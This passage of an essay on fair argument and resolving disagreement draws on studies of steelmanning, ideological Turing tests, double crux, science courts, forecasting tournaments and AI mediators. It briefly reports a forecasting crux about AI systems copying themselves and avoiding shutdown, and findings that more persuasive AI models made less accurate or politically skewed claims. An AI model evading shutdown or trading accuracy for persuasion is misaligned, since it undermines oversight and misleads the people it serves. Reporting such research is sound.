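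A steelman is much less useful for judging Dev, because the German study doesn't make his reasoning any better if he has never heard of it. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), argue that strengthening an argument can be a mistake, which they call the iron man fallacy. They also describe the opposite trick, the weak man, in which a critic reports an opponent's argument accurately but picks a poor one.

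People are especially likely to build iron men for their allies. When Ben mentions his eleven quiet years, Kira may think of Ada's comparison of death rates, because she knows it and it supports the same conclusion. She then gives Ben credit for Ada's reasoning. Similarly, Katz's argument about a superintelligent human may be better than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but it doesn't make the book's own argument stronger.

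Kira can also steelman the wrong argument because she starts from her own concerns. She cares most about safety, so the strongest case she makes against the plant might be about accidents, while Clara's is about delay.

### The ideological Turing test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to find out whether someone understands the other side. He was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman. Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test* quotes Krugman as saying that liberals can explain conservative views because "people like me actually do listen". LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* describes the test that Caplan, a libertarian, suggested they both take. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, and liberal readers would question them all for an hour and vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. The test is called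 the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human.

Researchers have since run simpler versions. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people in Britain who were for or against veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people on the side it imitated rated it at least as high as their average rating for their own side's genuine reasons, with that average rounded to the nearest point.

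| Writers | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Leavers imitating Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
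| Remainers imitating Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

The imitations did slightly worse than the genuine reasons in every row. Some of the passes are less impressive than they look. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons, so a vegan could pass by writing something that non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with. When Brand and colleagues counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%. The researchers also removed insults before showing the reasons to the raters. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic".

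People who passed had a somewhat higher opinion of their opponents. But people who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran an American version, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party assigned at random, so about half were pretending. Another 746 people tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even when they were reading about their own party and could earn up to $4 for being right. A computer model got about 70% right, so people missed some differences between the real and fake statements.

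Writers also guessed how many readers would believe them, and their guesses were unrelated to how well they did. So Kira can't rely on her own sense of how well she understands Clara's side. She has to show her version of it to someone who holds that view.

Both versions are easier than Caplan's because the judges couldn't ask questions. As a reader of Experimental History pointed out, anyone can write "I am a Republican". The topic may matter too. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law to describe each other's arguments, and they did it badly. Alternatively, people may do well enough with party slogans and short lists of reasons, but badly when they have to explain an argument about a particular law.

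The result also depends on who the judges are. A reader of Econlib, where Caplan proposed the test, noted that people may accurately describe a slightly different group from the one judging them. Kira might imitate a national anti-nuclear campaigner perfectly and still fail with Clara's friends, who mostly worry about how long the plant would take to build.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that Kira can tell good arguments from bad ones. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked what an opponent would say, not what the best reason was. Someone from Clara's side could pass as a supporter of the plant by repeating Ben's argument, since supporters like it.

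Arguing for the other side can also change people's minds for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one, in writing or in a debate. Those who argued the opposite side became less hostile to their opponents and moved towards their opponents' position. The drop in hostility faded after writing but was still there about two weeks after a debate, while the change in position lasted in both cases. These changes may be welcome in a divided town, but Little and Nunnari's participants also moved towards whichever side the researchers had assigned them, so Kira shouldn't take her shift as a sign that Clara's argument is good.

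### Payments and prompts for accuracy

Democrats and Republicans give very different answers to some factual questions about politics, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers shrank this gap by more than half. When they also paid people a little for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2023 that paying people to judge news headlines correctly cut partisan bias in their judgements by about 30%.

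These payments probably worked partly because some people had been giving answers that favored their party instead of saying what they believed. Payments do less when people are sincerely mistaken. Keller and colleagues paid for correct answers on political syllogisms, but the bias remained. Thaler's participants could win $10 for being accurate and still trusted the messages that suited them. The $4 payment also didn't help participants identify a fake Republican.

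Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2021 that rating the accuracy of a single headline was enough of a reminder to make people share more accurate news. The reminder affected what they shared, but they could already tell true headlines from false ones fairly well when asked.

Kira can give herself a reason to be accurate by betting. If she says the reactor will certainly open on time, she could offer to buy Clara nine dinners if it doesn't, in return for one if it does. If she doesn't want to make that bet, she is less than 90% sure. This bet would take years to settle, though, and betting works only for claims that somebody can check, so nobody can bet on whether an argument is good.

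### Marking two arguments

Kira now compares Ben's argument about the plant, which she likes, with Clara's, which she doesn't. She spends the same amount of time on each.

She begins by writing out the premises, including those that the speaker left unstated:

- **Ben:** The plant down the coast has run for eleven years without a serious accident. The new plant will be similar. An unsafe plant would probably have had an accident by now. So the new plant will be safe.
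- **Clara:** Seven of the nine other reactors of this design took more than ten years to build. Wind power with storage would take seven years. The new reactor will be like the others. The town should choose whatever closes the coal station soonest. So the town should choose wind.

Next she hides the conclusions by moving each argument to a subject she has no strong feelings about. Ben's argument becomes "This warehouse has stored fireworks for eleven years without a fire, so a second one next to the school will be safe." Kira wouldn't accept that. Clara's becomes "Seven of the nine bakeries that ordered this oven waited more than ten weeks, and the other oven takes seven weeks, so I should order that one." Kira would agree that the other oven will probably arrive first. But she might still order the slow one if it would last longer, so she also sees where Clara's argument is weakest.

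Then she spends ten minutes attacking each argument. Attacking Ben's feels unnatural, but she soon sees that even a very unsafe plant would run for eleven years without an accident about 90% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a very safe one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, and someone who was 50% sure that the plant was safe should move to about 53%.

Kira also finds problems with Clara's argument. The two reactors that didn't take more than ten years were the two most recent, so the builders may be getting faster. The figure of seven years for wind came from a company that sells turbines. Kira puts the chance that this figure is about right at 70%. If it is, she thinks there is a 65% chance that wind would be ready first, a bit less than the seven in nine that Clara's list suggests. If it isn't, she puts the chance at 50%. Her overall estimate that wind would be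 ready first is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 60%.

Finally, she records her marks separately:

| | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises** | The eleven years are real, but an unsafe plant would probably have got through them too. | The building records are correct. The figure for wind is doubtful. |
| **Inference** | Fails. The record barely changes the chance that the plant is safe. | Passes. The evidence makes it more likely than not that wind would be ready first, but not that being first matters most. |
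| **Conclusion** | Agree, because of Ada's death rates. | Disagree, because the plant would run for sixty years. |

Ben fails and Clara passes, though Kira still agrees with Ben and disagrees with Clara. Kira had been telling customers that the plant was the quickest way to close the coal station, but she now thinks there is only about a 40% chance that it is.

Nobody has tested this whole procedure, and it leaves plenty of room for bias. Substituting a different subject helps Kira judge the inference, but she still has to judge the premises, and most of the town's disagreements are about those. Her 70% and 65% are guesses, and a supporter of the plant might tend to guess low. She could check for this by asking what she would have guessed if a reactor company had promised seven years and wind farms had a record of delays.

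She also chose which arguments to compare. If she had picked Ada's and Dev's, she would have marked both fairly and found that her own side reasoned better. She can't judge from two arguments which side reasons better overall. To find out how strong the case against the plant is, she should ask Clara which arguments Clara thinks are best. Someone like Joshi's partisan, who agrees with her own side about everything, has particular reason to ask.

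## What can opposing sides do together to test each other's reasoning?

Kira marked Clara's argument alone, so she had to guess how far to trust the figure for wind power, and nobody was there to object if she guessed low. She and Clara could check the argument together, but the best way to do that depends on what they disagree about. They might disagree about a fact, such as how long the other reactors took to build, or a forecast, such as when this one would open. They might define a word differently, if Kira calls a plant safe when it kills fewer people than coal and Clara calls it safe only when it kills nobody. Or they might disagree about a value, such as how much weight to give the people who will inherit the waste.

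### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a way for scientists with conflicting models to resolve their dispute by designing tests of their competing predictions. First, each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. Then the two sides agree, sometimes with the help of a neutral umpire, on a method and on which results would change each side's view. They collect the data only after agreeing on these, and they publish the results together whichever side was right.

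People who dislike a result tend to find fault with the method, as Celniker and Ditto's participants did. That is harder when they helped choose the method.

In the best-known case, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to agree on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors people make when they judge by intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about a lot but mostly agreed, and they subtitled their 2009 paper "A Failure to Disagree".

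Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the reliability of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Much of their earlier conflict came from studying different jobs. A firefighter sees many fires and soon learns whether a hunch was right, but someone who predicts politics decades ahead gets little useful feedback. At the town's coal station, an operator's feeling that a turbine sounds wrong deserves attention, but the same operator's feeling about electricity demand in 2050 does not. Their tastes continued to differ, and they wrote that Kahneman was still fascinated by persistent errors and that Klein still recoiled when people mentioned biases.

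Kahneman and Klein mostly reinterpreted existing research, but Shauna Bowes and several colleagues who disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals collected new data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025) reports two studies of 6,181 Americans that measured how far people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Conservatives changed theirs less than liberals, and people with extreme views tended to change theirs less than moderates, but the effects were tiny. The results favored no camp outright and gave all of them a reason to stop making sweeping claims.

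### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The AI experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the two groups had barely engaged with each other's arguments.

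The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Half were sceptical of the danger from AI, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other half were worried about AI, and most of them were researchers recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The Institute wanted questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger by 2100.

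The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The figures below are medians.

| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
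| Chance that AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two medians shrank by about five percentage points, but argument explains little of the change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

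Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem either. When the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics' version of the worried case closely resembled what the worried participants wrote, and vice versa.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts about the most promising. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The worried group put the chance of this at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about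 21.5.

Part of the reason is that people who expect to become more worried later should already be more worried now. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe has a 0.1% chance can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever learning something that would raise that estimate to 1%.

Other popular topics made poor cruxes. The worried group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since solved some famous ones, but both groups had forecast that this would hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

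The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If by 2030 three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of extinction risk, the median worried participant would lower theirs to 6%. The median sceptic would raise theirs to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see a risk of at least 5%. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign that people they trusted had learned something.

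The groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The researchers studied only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the results may not hold for everyone in the dispute. The preparation was also uneven, since the sceptics read essays on why AI might be dangerous and could question experts on AI risk, but the researchers describe no equivalent programme for the worried group. If the sceptics had changed their views a lot, this imbalance would have been a reason to doubt the result.

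Adversarial collaboration works best on disputes about facts that a study can settle within a few years. It can show where two sides disagree about a forecast for 2100, but not which side is right. The table suggests that much of this dispute is about timing and how well society would respond in the meantime.

### Double crux

Few residents of the town can spend 80 hours on a disagreement. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a shorter method called double crux. Two people look for one claim that is a crux for both of them, so that if either changed their mind about it, they would change sides. They do this in roughly four steps:

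1. They state the disagreement in concrete terms, with numbers where possible.
2. Each separately writes down what would change their own mind.
3. They compare lists and look for a claim on which they disagree and which would move both.
4. They imagine learning the answer and check whether they really would change sides.

If the shared claim is too vague to investigate, they repeat the steps with that claim.

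Suppose Ada and Clara try this. Ada says the town should build the reactor, and Clara says it should build wind turbines with batteries. Ada's first reason is that coal smoke kills people, but Clara agrees, so that can't be what divides them. Clara's first reason is that the reactor would open late. Ada agrees it probably would, but says she would still want it because she expects the wind farm to need the coal station as a backup.

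Clara, who favors wind, says she would rather wait for the reactor if the coal station had to stay open for calm weeks in winter. Ada, who favors the reactor, says she would choose wind if the batteries could carry the town through such a week. They have found a double crux, a question whose answer could change either person's mind: could the proposed batteries supply the town through the longest calm spell it is likely to get in winter? They can compare the batteries' capacity with past weather and electricity use without arguing about each other's motives.

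Cruxes also limit how confident people can be. If Clara would reject wind whenever the batteries were inadequate, she can't be surer that wind is the right choice than she is that the batteries are adequate. If she is 80% sure about wind but only 60% sure about the batteries, either she is too confident about wind, or the batteries aren't a crux because she has other reasons to support wind even if they are inadequate.

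Critics of the method think that on complicated questions, careful people tend to rely on many considerations, none of which would change their minds alone. Few people would then have a crux, and two opponents would share one even less often. Opponents who do find a shared crux may both be giving a single issue too much weight. Strong cruxes were hard to find in the AI study, which supports this worry. The method's teachers reply that even an imperfect search for cruxes makes conversations less combative.

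The evidence for double crux is thin and comes mostly from CFAR's own staff and from people who chose to attend its workshops. About half of those attendees reported finding a double crux, and those who did tended to rate the conversation as more valuable. But people may call a conversation valuable because they enjoyed it, whether or not it brought them closer to the truth.

*Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques* proposes a better test, which has no results yet. Pairs of people who disagree about a question with a definite answer would talk for at least half an hour. Some would get no advice, some would get general advice about good conversation, and some would learn double crux. Everyone would earn more for giving accurate probabilities afterwards. The group with general advice is important because double crux may add nothing beyond curiosity and good manners.

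Double crux should suit two people with similar goals who have to make a practical decision that depends on a fact or a short-term forecast. It can also clear up a dispute over definitions early, since people start by saying what they mean by "safe". If Ada and Clara's crux turns out to be how much they owe to later generations, weather records won't settle it, but they will know that they can stop arguing about batteries.

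### The science court

In the late 1960s the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal procedure for disputes in which experts contradicted each other in public. In his science court, advocates from each side would state the facts as they saw them and cross-examine each other. Scientists from other fields would act as judges and publish what was known and what wasn't. Their findings would stand until new evidence arrived.

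The court would leave value judgments to the public and its representatives. Mazur explains that its judges might decide whether a given amount of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but that they would have no special wisdom about how many cancers to accept in return for electricity.

Such a referee could insist on clear answers. Mazur notes that experts under attack tend to protect themselves by wording their claims so that opponents have little chance to refute them clearly, which makes it very hard for a layman to work out who is claiming what. If a referee had asked Gofman and Bond to write out their calculations, everyone would soon have seen that they were using different doses.

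A presidential task force worked out detailed plans for a science court in 1976, but nobody ever ran a full-scale trial, partly because each side had a reason to stay away. Established scientists, like those Mazur had approached about power lines, could fear that taking part would lend their opponents credibility. People outside the establishment feared that a hearing confined to science would leave out what they cared about. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota proposed a science court for a dispute over a power line across farmland. Many of the farmers objected on political grounds, questioning whether anyone needed the line and who should bear the cost, and the hearing never took place. The introduction to a 1993 symposium, *The Science Court Is Dead*, concedes that the "marketplace for social innovation" had largely rejected the idea.

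In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects to Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and values. One difficulty is that someone has to choose which facts to investigate. A court that ruled only on the reactor's accident rate would favour Ada's concerns over Clara's, even if it got the rate right. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* describes a revised court in which experts still cross-examine each other, but a jury of randomly selected citizens decides the policy question. This court could consider values, but it would lose the simplicity of ruling on the facts alone.

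Mazur, who calls himself an agnostic about the science court, later examined small university experiments with the procedure. In *The Science Court* (1993), he concludes that the judges, its most controversial feature, were probably unnecessary for his original purpose. If he is right, the town could do without a court, and Ada and Clara could each write a page of factual claims, answer the other's page line by line, and give the council a list of what they still dispute. This would suit a technical dispute over facts if both were willing to take part.

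### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for near-term events, and the organizers score them afterwards. Suppose Ada says there is an 80% chance that the builders will pour the reactor's foundations by next June, and Clara says 30%. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the builders miss the deadline, Ada scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Clara scores 0.3² = 0.09. If they meet it, Ada scores 0.04 and Clara 0.49.

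This rule rewards honesty. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she can expect a worse score of 0.30, and if she hedges and says 50%, she can expect 0.25. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, though, because a sensible 30% forecast will look bad three times in ten.

The American intelligence agencies' research arm ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most questions had an answer within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

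Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made forecasts over much longer periods. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

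By the time the Institute reviewed the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
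| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much of climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term danger, so neither side can use its record so far to show that it is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

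Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of existential risk is slow, and that it is hard to find early events that stand in for the distant outcome. Tetlock and other colleagues suggest a partial remedy in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Rival schools would negotiate reputational bets and say beforehand how much each result should change their views, and someone would record who honoured the bets.

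Forecasting tournaments may also make people's opinions more moderate. In 2019 Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that participants became more moderate in their political attitudes and thought their opponents less extreme. Someone who has to choose between 60% and 70% can't simply say that a policy will be a disaster. But moderate opinions aren't necessarily closer together. The 2022 tournament did little to narrow the disagreement between experts and superforecasters on AI, even though it rewarded persuasion.

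Forecasting tournaments suit short-term questions with clear answers. They can't settle a dispute over values, and they help with definitions only by requiring the organizers to choose one before anybody can score a forecast.

### AI as mediator

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI can help people with opposing views. In one of the largest experiments, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine. In small groups in Britain, each member wrote an opinion on a public question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members ranked and criticized them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

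This is promising for disputes over values, where people want terms they can all accept. It is less useful for finding out who is right, because the AI's task was to win agreement. Asked about the reactor, such a system might produce "the town should put safety first", which Ada, Ben, Clara and Dev could all sign without settling their disagreement.

Other experiments have used AI to change beliefs about facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust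 in machines. However, the experimenters decided beforehand which side the AI should take. That is reasonable for a well-refuted conspiracy theory, but in a live dispute between Ada and Clara, nobody knows beforehand which side is right.

AI debate is closer to a science court. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI systems defended different answers to a question about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges who followed the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Each question had an agreed answer, and the debaters could quote from the story, so for the town the method would work best on factual claims that somebody can check against a document, such as the builders' records.

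An AI that helps two sides can also be biased. A mediator could treat arguments about reactors and turbines unequally, just as Yang's AI agents sometimes analysed the same data differently under different labels. Persuasive skill is a separate danger. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. In another set of experiments that year, on elections in three countries, AI models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones.

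Ada and Clara can check an AI mediator for some of these faults. They could give it the same argument twice, once for the reactor and once for the wind farm, and see whether it raises the same objections. Each could also correct the mediator's summary of her own view before the other reads it. That would catch a distorted argument, but not the omission of a good argument that neither of them had thought of.
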